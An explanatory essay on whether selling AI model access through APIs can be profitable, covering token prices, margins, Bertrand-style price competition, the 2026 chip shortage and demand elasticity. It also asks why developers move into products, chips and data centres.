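# Why selling access to AI models through APIs may be unprofitable, and why developers move into products, chips and data centres

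## What a model API is and how its profit is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to read text and write replies. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. They earn money partly by selling finished products, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and partly by selling other companies access to the models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests to a model through the API, and the customer pays for the use.

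Some commentators, and some people who run AI companies, think that developers will earn very little from selling access to their models, because rival models are close substitutes, buyers can change supplier cheaply, and each model soon needs an expensive replacement. They think developers must instead profit by selling products built on their models, designing their own chips and controlling their own data centres. If they are right, a few large companies will probably control every step from the chip to the chatbot. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "profit" means, which is easier to see from a single sale.

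### One request and its bill

Suppose a small company makes software that answers shoppers' questions for online stores. The company is an application developer, meaning it builds its product on a model bought from someone else. When a shopper asks how to return a pair of shoes, the software combines its standing instructions, the store's returns policy, the conversation so far and the new question into a request. It sends the request to the model provider's computers, which split the text into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The model reads the whole input and then writes its answer one token at a time. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The provider sends back the answer with a count of the tokens used, and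 the shopper may never learn which model wrote it.

Providers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). Output usually costs five or six times as much as input. According to OpenAI, the bill is calculated by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, if the shoe request has 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the input costs 4 cents and the output 1 cent.

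Much of that input is the same in every request. If the instructions and the returns policy make up 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens, the developer can pay Anthropic to keep them in a cache, which temporarily holds text the model has already processed. Caching them for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, a little more than ordinary input, and reading them again costs $0.20 per million each time. The first request costs 5.8 cents and each one in the next few minutes costs just under 2 cents, so a busy store saves more than half its bill.

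Anthropic also halves its input and output prices for batches of requests that need no immediate answer, which lets a provider run the work when its machines would otherwise be idle. It charges double for a fast mode. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 can therefore cost $10 in a batch, $20 at the standard price or $40 in fast mode.

The differences between models are much larger. The table below gives list prices from the autumn of 2026 and the cost of the shoe request without caching. The Claude Fable 5.2 prices come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the prices for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *Pricing*.

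| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Shoe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 10 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | 1.25 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 12.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 0.26 cents |

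List prices are an imperfect guide to what a provider earns and what a task costs. Large customers negotiate discounts, so a provider can receive well below the published rate per token. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Franzen reports costs from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable 5.2, at one setting, averaged $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, averaged $12.82 for almost the same score. At Fable's highest-effort setting, the average rose to $44.70, and the score was lower than at the next setting down.

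### The layers of the business

People in the industry describe AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then the data centres that house them, then models, and products at the top. Through an API, a developer sells the model layer by itself. Vertical integration means one company operates at several layers, as Google does when it builds its Gemini models into its office software.

Moving up the stack means moving towards the end user, and moving down means moving towards chips and data centres. Some writers use "up the stack" for any move beyond selling models, including chip design, although chips lie below the model. Economists, confusingly, call the customer's end "downstream". Narayanan and Kapur use the strict sense in *Up the Stack*. They also note that the layer depends on what the customer is paying for, and that a company can charge by the token at any layer. For example,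 a coding assistant that bills by the token is still a product.

### Three levels of profit

People who call the API business healthy or hopeless may mean any of three figures, which can be far apart. For example, an invented company sells 1,000 trillion tokens in one year, all through its API, at an average price of $2 per million.

| | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.0 | 100% |
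| Marginal cost of the tokens, at $0.50 per million | −0.5 | |
| Left after marginal cost | 1.5 | 75% |
| Reserved machines standing idle | −0.3 | |
| Commission to cloud companies that resell the model | −0.2 | |
| Gross profit | 1.0 | 50% |
| Training new models | −1.1 | |
| Research, salaries and sales | −0.7 | |
| Operating loss | −0.8 | −40% |

The margin on a token is the share of its price left after subtracting its marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more token. If a million tokens sell for $2 and cost 50 cents in chip time and electricity, the margin is 75%.

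Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting all the direct costs of serving customers, but not training, research or staff. It is lower, at 50%, because the company has to reserve enough machines for its busiest hour and pay for them at night as well. The figure also depends on bookkeeping. A company that counts the cost of answering free users as marketing will report a higher gross margin than one that spends the same amount but counts it as a cost of service.

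Operating margin is what remains after all running costs, including training and research. For this company it is minus 40%. Companies also publish "adjusted" operating margins, which leave out some costs, and the choice of which costs to leave out matters a great deal. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. In a fast-growing company it can be far above the revenue earned over the past twelve months, so comparing it with a year's costs makes the business look better than it is.

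The invented company loses money overall and still gains from every token it sells. If it closed the API and went on training models, it would lose $2.1 billion instead of $0.8 billion. What it needs is volume or a better price, and a short formula shows how much:

operating profit = Q × (p − c) − F

Q is the quantity sold, in millions of tokens. The price the company keeps after commission, p, is $1.80 per million tokens, and the marginal cost, c, is $0.50. F is the $2.1 billion of costs that do not vary with sales: idle reserve machines, training, research, salaries and sales staff. Each million tokens contributes $1.30 towards F, so the company breaks even at about 1,600 trillion tokens, some 60% more than it sells now. If competition halves its price, each million tokens still contributes 40 cents, but the company has to sell more than five times its present volume to cover training and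 its other fixed costs, even if it needs no more reserve machines.

API profit is harder to measure at real companies, partly because the same model usually serves both the API and the developer's own products. There is no single correct way to divide the training cost between them, so an API business can look profitable or heavily loss-making depending on the share assigned to it.

### Four claims

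The case against the API business comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. Competition pushes the price of tokens down towards the cost of serving them.
2. The margin that remains does not pay for training, because developers must keep replacing their models.
3. Products, chips and data centres offer better returns.
4. Only a few providers, each working at several layers of the stack, survive.

The claim about prices depends mostly on how easily buyers can change supplier. Their switching cost is whatever they lose in money, time or quality by doing so, and many avoid having to switch by multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once. The claim also depends on how much buyers will pay for a frontier model, one at or near the best capability available at the time, when they could use an open-weight model instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned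 numbers that make the model work, so any company can download it, run it and sell access to it. Falling prices alone do not prove the claim, because the margin still grows if, for example, the price halves while the cost of serving falls by two thirds.

The argument is weakest where it moves from training costs to products and chips. Low profits in one business are not evidence of high profits in another, and the argument's proponents disagree about where developers should move. Narayanan and Kapur expect durable profits above the model, in products and in software embedded in customers' companies. They count chips and data centres among the foundation layers and doubt that investment there will be profitable, since the builders of railways, telephone networks and other infrastructure seldom captured the value they created. Developers building data centres are instead concerned with securing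 enough machines at a bearable cost. They often do this through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not they use it. These contracts can lower the cost of each token while adding to F.

If only a few providers survive, the price competition that made the API unprofitable may ease, and selling tokens could become profitable again. The survivors would also have power over application developers, who would depend on them while competing with their products. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a supplier shuts out or weakens such rivals by refusing to sell them what they need, lowering its quality or overcharging for it.

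### Early versions of the argument

Narayanan and Kapur trace the first prominent version of this argument to a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated inside the company in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), noting that it disagreed with the contents. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from its rivals. Sernau thought Google had none, because outsiders were using Meta's leaked LLaMA model to catch up at tiny cost. One of his examples was Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train. In more than half of comparisons, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about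 as good.

The $100 covered only the last stage of training, on top of a model that Meta had already paid to build, so the memo's argument applies much more to the price of a finished model than to the cost of making one. Its forecast that open models would overtake OpenAI's has not come true at the frontier. Narayanan and Kapur still place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google there, though they find open-weight models good enough for a growing share of uses. Sernau's remedy was also quite different from the later ones. He proposed that Google publish some of its own small models and profit from owning the platform that others built on, as it had with Chrome and Android.

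Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the model developer Cohere, said on the podcast 20VC, in *Chips, Models or Applications; Where is the Value in AI* (2024), that selling only models would be "like a zero margin business". He blamed price dumping and models given away free. According to OODA Loop, a technology news service, he qualified this by saying that margins were low "at least now". He also expected the business to be large and growing, and thought models would be attractive in the long term, with products bringing in money until then. Gomez had an interest in the matter, as Cohere was competing with the companies he accused of dumping. He was describing a price war, which reduces the margin on each token even before training costs are counted.

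In March 2025, Alexander Doria, who works on training open models at the company Pleias, published an essay called "The Model is the Product", which New Savanna's *Into the digital wilderness and beyond LLMs* (2025) quotes at length. He calculated that, after the efficiency gains of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the world's available chips could supply everyone on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day from a frontier model, far more than people were using. He concluded that selling tokens no longer worked for model providers, who had "to move higher up in the value chain". He expected them to train models for particular jobs and sell the results directly, which would hurt the application developers that investors had funded.

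That calculation may well have been right about supply, but demand grew. Narayanan and Kapur describe a surge in use as companies took up AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task. By 2026 people in the industry were complaining of a shortage of tokens. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as more data centres open, putting pressure on prices again.

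## Why competition may push token prices down to cost

Narayanan and Kapur base their forecast about token prices on an argument the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made in 1883. He was reviewing a theory by Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which a few rival sellers of the same good choose how much to produce and all make a profit. Bertrand objected that sellers choose prices, and that each would want to undercut the others. If they do, even two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because real companies with only a few rivals usually do make money.

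### Undercutting, step by step

The argument assumes that sellers offer identical goods, have the same marginal cost, can change their prices at any time and can serve all the customers they attract. It also assumes that buyers choose the cheapest seller and can switch at no cost.

Suppose demand for tokens follows P = 10 − Q, where P is the price in dollars per million tokens and Q is the number of tokens sold each day, in trillions. At $10 nobody buys, and each $1 cut in price raises sales by a trillion tokens a day. Serving a million tokens costs $2. A margin of $1 per million tokens on a trillion tokens comes to $1 million.

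A developer with no rivals would charge $6 per million tokens, the price that earns it the most. It would sell 4 trillion tokens a day and make $4 on each million, or $16 million a day. If a second developer with an equally good model also charges $6, they split the market and make $8 million each. If one of them then drops its price to $5.90, every buyer moves to it. It sells 4.1 trillion tokens and makes almost $16 million, while its rival makes nothing. The rival does best to reply with something like $5.80, and the two keep undercutting each other.

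The price cuts stop at $2, because below that a developer loses money on every token. A developer that charges more than its rival loses every customer. Adding more developers would not change the price. Buyers now use 8 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as when there was one seller, but neither developer earns anything towards its training costs. Operating profit is Q × (p − c) − F, and p − c is now zero, so each developer loses F however much it sells.

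A developer can still profit from selling identical tokens if its costs are lower than its rivals'. If one developer can serve a million tokens for $2 and the others need $3, the cheaper one can charge $2.99, take the whole market and keep a margin of 99 cents. The lower costs can come from better chips or software, and the profit lasts as long as rivals cannot copy them.

### How well inference fits

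Bertrand's conditions are strict, and most industries escape at least one of them. Narayanan and Kapur think that inference meets them unusually well.

They consider the models largely interchangeable. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave similarly, and buyers can easily see the similarity in hundreds of public benchmarks. They contrast this with Apple, which avoids competing on measurable features such as processor speed or camera resolution and advertises a product that "just works". A model developer would find that approach hard to copy while customers can look up its benchmark scores.

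They also think the developers' costs are similar, because knowledge spreads quickly and the companies have adopted each major training method at almost the same time. This is probably the weakest of the conditions. Bertrand's argument doesn't depend on training costs, only on the cost of producing one more token, which can vary a great deal. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared ways of running the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on the same Nvidia chip. The chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three software techniques and about 14,000 with all of them. The gap was wider on newer hardware. Such techniques spread, so the advantage may not last, but at any moment two developers could have very different costs for a similar token.

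A railway was often the only line into a district, but an AI developer can serve customers almost anywhere from the same data centres, so location does not protect it from competitors. Railways and utilities at times colluded to keep their prices up. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that frontier developers could do this, because sellers of slightly weaker models would undercut them. Buyers can also switch suppliers easily, partly because routing tools let a program send the same request to any of several providers.

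Narayanan and Kapur use a calculation to challenge the common argument that developers will make up for thin margins with volume. Investment in AI infrastructure is projected to reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

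The calculation is too harsh. Companies normally deduct part of the cost of their equipment each year before working out net margin, so a company with a 5% net margin already charges enough to cover its chips. The calculation holds only if the 5% is what remains before paying for the machines, and airlines, which Narayanan and Kapur use for comparison, don't report their margins that way. Still, if the price of a token covers only the cost of running the machines, no volume of sales will pay for building them.

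### The commodity trap and its precedents

Narayanan and Kapur call it a "commodity trap" when a company's product is valuable to customers but so similar to rivals' products that the company earns almost nothing. They looked for this trap in six industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing.

At first, while demand exceeded capacity, American railways returned an estimated 15% a year on the capital invested in them up to 1860, counting indirect benefits. Then the network caught up with demand, competition squeezed margins and many of the companies went bankrupt. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies increased capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, often too little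 to cover the cost of their capital, although businesses of every kind depend on air travel.

Two of the six industries, cloud computing and chip manufacturing, mostly escaped this. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, sell managed services that are awkward to leave, and commit customers to minimum spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure company has to either make it hard for customers to leave, as software companies do, or dominate its market. They don't expect any developer to dominate frontier models, so they recommend moving up the stack into products.

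Six industries are a small sample, and cloud computing is arguably the industry most similar to the API business. Cloud companies also charge by usage for computing that several rivals offer, but they found ways to keep their customers.

Researchers also disagree about why the older industries earned so little. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts much of it down to regulation. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage, so competition can't have been the only thing holding railways back. Congress had passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, although its limits took nearly two decades to become effective. Railways had to charge by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a more valuable crop thanks to the railway kept the gain. Electricity companies likewise sold power at regulated rates, whatever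 a factory made with it. No regulator limits the price of a token. Kshirsagar adds that, unlike railways and electricity companies, the large cloud companies that sell AI can see which customers are prospering and have the skills to compete with them.

Kshirsagar's objection matters most if one or two suppliers come to dominate. Price caps restrain a company that could otherwise charge more, such as the only railway in a county. They don't explain the collapse in the price of fibre capacity, or why American airlines kept earning so little after the government stopped setting fares in 1978. Three equally good developers with spare machines would undercut each other with or without price regulation. Narayanan and Kapur accept that the history is open to dispute, and say this is why they also rely on the theory.

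### Ways out of the paradox

For more than a century, economists have shown that Bertrand's result can fail when one of his assumptions is relaxed. In 1897 Francis Edgeworth questioned the assumption that a seller can serve every customer. A developer gains from undercutting its rivals only if it has enough machines for the customers who arrive. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if two firms choose how much capacity to build before they compete on price, they can end up with the profits Cournot had predicted.

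In the token example, suppose three developers each build enough capacity to serve 2 trillion tokens a day. Buyers will take all 6 trillion at a price of $4. Each developer then makes $2 on every million tokens, a margin of 50%, and earns $4 million a day. None of them has a reason to move:

- A developer that cuts its price gains nothing, because its machines are already full.
- If it raises its price to $5, its rivals still sell their 4 trillion tokens, and only 1 trillion is left for it. Its profit falls to $3 million.
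- If it builds capacity for a third trillion and the price drops to $3 so that buyers take everything, its profit is again $3 million.

This depends on capacity staying scarce. If each developer could supply 4 trillion tokens, any two of them could meet the whole demand of 8 trillion at $2, and the price would go back to $2. Edgeworth found that prices may never settle when capacity is between those levels. Sellers undercut one another until one notices that its rivals have little capacity left and raises its price again.

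Differences between models also protect margins. Suppose two developers each sell 2 trillion tokens a day at $4 per million, with a margin of $2, and some customers prefer each model, perhaps because it suits their code or their style of writing. If one developer cuts its price by $1 and wins only 1 trillion more tokens a day, it will sell 3 trillion at a margin of $1 and earn $3 million a day instead of $4 million, so it has no reason to make the cut.

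A clear lead in quality also lets a developer charge more than cost until a rival catches up. If customers would pay $3 more per million tokens for the better model, and a rival sells the weaker one at its cost of $2, the leader can charge almost $5.

Bertrand also assumed that sellers compete only once, as Narayanan and Kapur note, but real developers set prices against the same rivals month after month. If three developers all charge $6 in the example, each makes a profit of about $5.3 million a day. A developer that undercuts the other two can make almost $16 million on the first day, but if they respond by permanently cutting their prices to $2, it makes no profit afterwards. It would have made about as much in three days by keeping its price at $6. So prices can stay high without any agreement, provided that all the developers expect to be in business for a long time.

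Narayanan and Kapur count the freedom to change prices as a reason to expect competition, but it can help to prevent it, because the faster rivals can match a cut, the less anyone gains by making one. Their point about weaker models is a stronger reason to expect competition. Three frontier developers might hold back from a price war, but the many companies that sell access to open-weight models have little reason to. Frontier developers can charge more than these companies only to the extent that their models are better.

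### The computing shortage of 2026

Capacity did run short in 2026. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and many developers rent them by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracked rents for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, by surveying more than 100 market participants. Renting one on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 chips, a modest order, had sold out. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

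Demand had jumped as companies adopted AI agents and people generated more images and video. Supply was slow to respond because memory chip prices had soared, server makers had raised their own prices by even more, and some operators had then delayed or abandoned new installations.

Nishball and colleagues argued in May that this scarcity would keep competition from eliminating developers' profits. No single developer had enough computing power to serve the whole market, so none could capture it by cutting prices. As evidence of the shortage, they pointed to Anthropic, which was restricting its coding agent, Claude Code, to people who paid $100 a month or more and blocking some outside programs from using its models. A company with spare computing power would be unlikely to turn customers away. They also thought frontier models had pricing power apart from the shortage. Claude Opus cost five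 to six times as much per token as the open-weight Kimi K2.6, and they saw very little pressure from Kimi on Opus's price.

This applies Edgeworth's argument to real companies, and it is persuasive for the spring of 2026. But SemiAnalysis itself attributes the growth in Anthropic's margins so far to lower production costs, and the company had cut Opus's price by two thirds in late 2025, so the margins do not show that scarcity had pushed prices up. SemiAnalysis also has a stake in a busy market, because it arranges GPU rentals and sells research to investors.

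A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily benefit the AI developers that rent them. If a batch of tokens sells for $4 and costs $2 to serve, developers will outbid one another for extra chips, and the chips' owners can raise rents until they capture much of the $2 margin. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, explains why he expected computing to become more expensive. He thinks that when the supply of new chips is limited, an old chip's rent depends on what it can earn. Newer models do better work and take less computing to run, so an H100 can produce more tokens than it could three years earlier, and each token is worth more. The usual assumption was that old chips lose value as better ones appear, so an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 might rent for $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Patel thinks this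 would be right if manufacturers could make unlimited numbers of new chips.

On this view, the gains go to whoever secured computing capacity early. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and had seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour on two- or three-year contracts. A developer with a five-year contract at an old price has much lower costs than one that has to buy in a hurry. As in Bertrand's example with unequal costs, the early buyer keeps a margin even if the models are identical. Patel still thinks competition limits how far developers' margins can rise.

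The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that more expensive chips might also favour the best models. If a good apple costs $2 and a poor one $1, a tax of $1 on each cuts the good apple's price from twice the poor one's to one and a half times, and more people will choose it. Dylan Patel agreed, and gave the example of a chip that produces twice as many tokens of Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller model, as of Opus. But in that case a rise in the chip's rent adds twice as much to the cost of an Opus token as to that of a Sonnet token, so the ratio between their costs stays the same. The ratio falls only when the better model needs less than its proportionate share of extra computing, for instance because it finishes a task in fewer attempts.

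Narayanan and Kapur predicted in July that new data centres and better algorithms would end the shortage. High rents encourage companies to build, and the new machines arrive a year or two later, all at about the same time. New track ended the good years of the American railways in much the same way.

The evidence since then is mixed. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual deals in mid-October still put the H100's rental price far above its level a year before. That is hard to reconcile with Kshirsagar's claim that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. But Michael Parekh (2026) found in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip had risen 48% since late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. More efficient models could explain part of that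 fall, but falling prices are not what one would expect if scarce chips allowed developers to charge whatever a token is worth to the customer.

Then chip rents began to fall. Parekh reports that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. Rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30% to 40% within a few weeks, according to Cailianshe's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), a Chinese wire story that relays reporting by The Information. The story attributes the drop to new American export controls, which left more chips on the US market, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which had reduced demand.

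Not all of the chip rental market has eased. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, as reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk benefits from higher rental prices because he has chips to rent out, but his claim is plausible, and frontier developers need large clusters most.

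Cheaper chips would at first help developers that rent on short contracts, because their costs would fall before token prices did. Those prices would come under pressure later, once several developers had more chips than they could use and would rather sell tokens cheaply than leave chips idle. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Brokers say some AI startups are already quietly trying to pass on servers they rent, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

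## What API prices and buyers' choices show

Different measures of AI prices have moved in different ways since 2023. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen sharply, the price of the best models has fallen much more slowly, and buyers' total bills have grown.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through a single API. OpenRouter sends each request to a company that runs the chosen model. It charges the customer that company's price per token plus a fee of about 5%. The price data run from July 2023 to December 2025, and the usage data cover 2025. The paper compares models using the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks.

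They also had Microsoft's daily records of how much each business customer of its Azure cloud used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and Fradkin also works at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. A later version, which Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, uses only the OpenRouter data.

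### The cost of a fixed capability

Demirer and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of the index over time. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens, and a thousandfold drop from that price would bring it to 3 cents.

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question.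 Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI earlier estimated declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about 3-fold on a harder one. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and their own figures are not exact.

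They also found that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. So a task that costs $1 when a model first manages it costs about 34 cents three months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competition and better technology bring the price down. That fits a developer having a temporary lead in quality, but the figures don't separate the effects of competition and better technology, so they don't show whether margins shrank.

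Part of the decline in prices comes from the frontier developers' own smaller models, as with o3 and Luna. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees this as one reason open-weight models threaten the developers less than they seem to. A customer who wants a cheaper model can stay with OpenAI, but OpenAI then receives about 1/725 as much for the same question. Its cheap models therefore protect its share of customers much better than its revenue, and it has to sell those customers far more answers, or harder ones, to make up the difference.

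### The price of the best model and the size of the bill

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices charged between 2020 and 2026, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models under 50 cents and about every 1.55 years among those between 50 cents and $5. Prices above $5 did not fall steadily.

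These rates are rough, because a smooth decline explains less than a third of the variation in either of the cheaper groups. The result for expensive models also follows partly from how the group is defined, since a top model that drops below $5 leaves the group and can't lower its average. Claude Opus 5.5, at $4, doesn't count as a flagship under this rule.

Among OpenAI's leading general models, GPT-3 cost $60 in 2020, GPT-4 cost $30 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra costs $10. That sixfold fall in six years is large for most industries but much slower than 13-fold a year. The fall was not smooth, since OpenAI charged $150 for o1-pro, a model that reasoned at length before answering.

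Du takes the high prices of reasoning models as a sign of market power. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released R1 at 55 cents, and Du argues that no company could have offered reasoning so cheaply if it were expensive to provide. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing.

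Developers seldom changed the price of a closed model once it was on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, against 10.5% for open-weight models. Instead, developers released better models at the old price, as when Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. Customers on OpenRouter paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025, while the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, so they mostly gained better quality rather than lower prices. The sharp drop in Anthropic's token prices in the autumn of 2026 suggests that this may be changing.

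The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimated that businesses' total yearly spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The survey figures cover all AI spending, including finished products.

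### What a price cut does to revenue

Bills can rise while prices fall because customers use more tokens. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a token halves, and the elasticity is the same all the way down:

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | down 29% |
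| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 2.2 times as many | up 8% |
| 2 | four times as many | doubled |

If the elasticity is near one, sellers can't count on the extra volume from lower prices to pay for training. Suppose the cost of serving a token and its price both halve, so that sellers keep the same percentage margin. With an elasticity of one, they serve twice as many tokens and have the same amount of money left for training.

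Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host charging 1% less sold about 1.11% more tokens, an elasticity of 1.11. They used open-weight models, because many companies host the same model at different prices. They compared each host's daily sales with its price, after allowing for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

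That is the elasticity for one seller, and the elasticity for the whole market is smaller. Suppose ten hosts sell the same model. If one cuts its price by 10%, its sales might rise 30%, mostly because customers switch from the other hosts. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, customers have no new reason to switch, and total sales might rise only 5%. The elasticity is 3 for the single host and 0.5 for the market. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity barely above one for single hosts, so they infer that the market's is below one, at least in the short run. If so, a general price cut would reduce the industry's revenue.

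This bears on a popular prediction about AI called the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Cheaper serving of tokens increases total spending on computing only if the market's elasticity is above one. Demirer and colleagues doubt that it is above one in the short run, but leave open that it could be over several years. A company may need months to build anything that uses cheaper tokens, and responses to day-to-day price changes can't capture that later demand.

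*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that daily use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, while daily revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per token therefore roughly halved. But OpenRouter was also attracting new customers and adding better models, so the growth can't all be a response to price.

The estimate of 1.11 is probably too low even for a single host. When a host becomes popular, its machines fill up, and it may slow down or raise its price. Price and sales then rise together, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues say they could not fully remove this problem. OpenRouter also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its routing software.

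### From elasticity to margin

A seller's elasticity also determines the margin that earns it the most. If a developer raises its price by 1%, it gains 1% of the price on every token it still sells. It also loses some sales, and on each lost token it gives up the difference between price and cost. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal, which gives a simple rule:

(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

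The developer with no rivals in the earlier example charged $6 per million tokens, which cost $2 to serve, and sold 4 trillion a day. If it raised its price by 6 cents, or 1%, it would earn about $240,000 more a day on the tokens it still sold, but it would lose 1.5% of its sales and about $240,000 of daily profit with them. Its elasticity is therefore 1.5. A seller's most profitable margin is 1 divided by its elasticity, which is two thirds for this developer and 20% for a seller with an elasticity of 5. If rivals sell an identical token, a seller's elasticity is very high and its margin shrinks to almost nothing, which is Bertrand's result.

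The rule uses the seller's own elasticity, measured while rivals keep their prices fixed. The market's elasticity works only for a monopoly. The rule fails when the elasticity is one or less, because the seller could then always earn more by raising its price. It assumes the seller wants the most profit now, so it doesn't describe a developer that sells cheaply to win customers. If the machines are full, the cost has to include what they could have earned from other work. A developer with several models also loses less from raising a price than the rule implies, since a customer who leaves its expensive model may move to its cheaper one.

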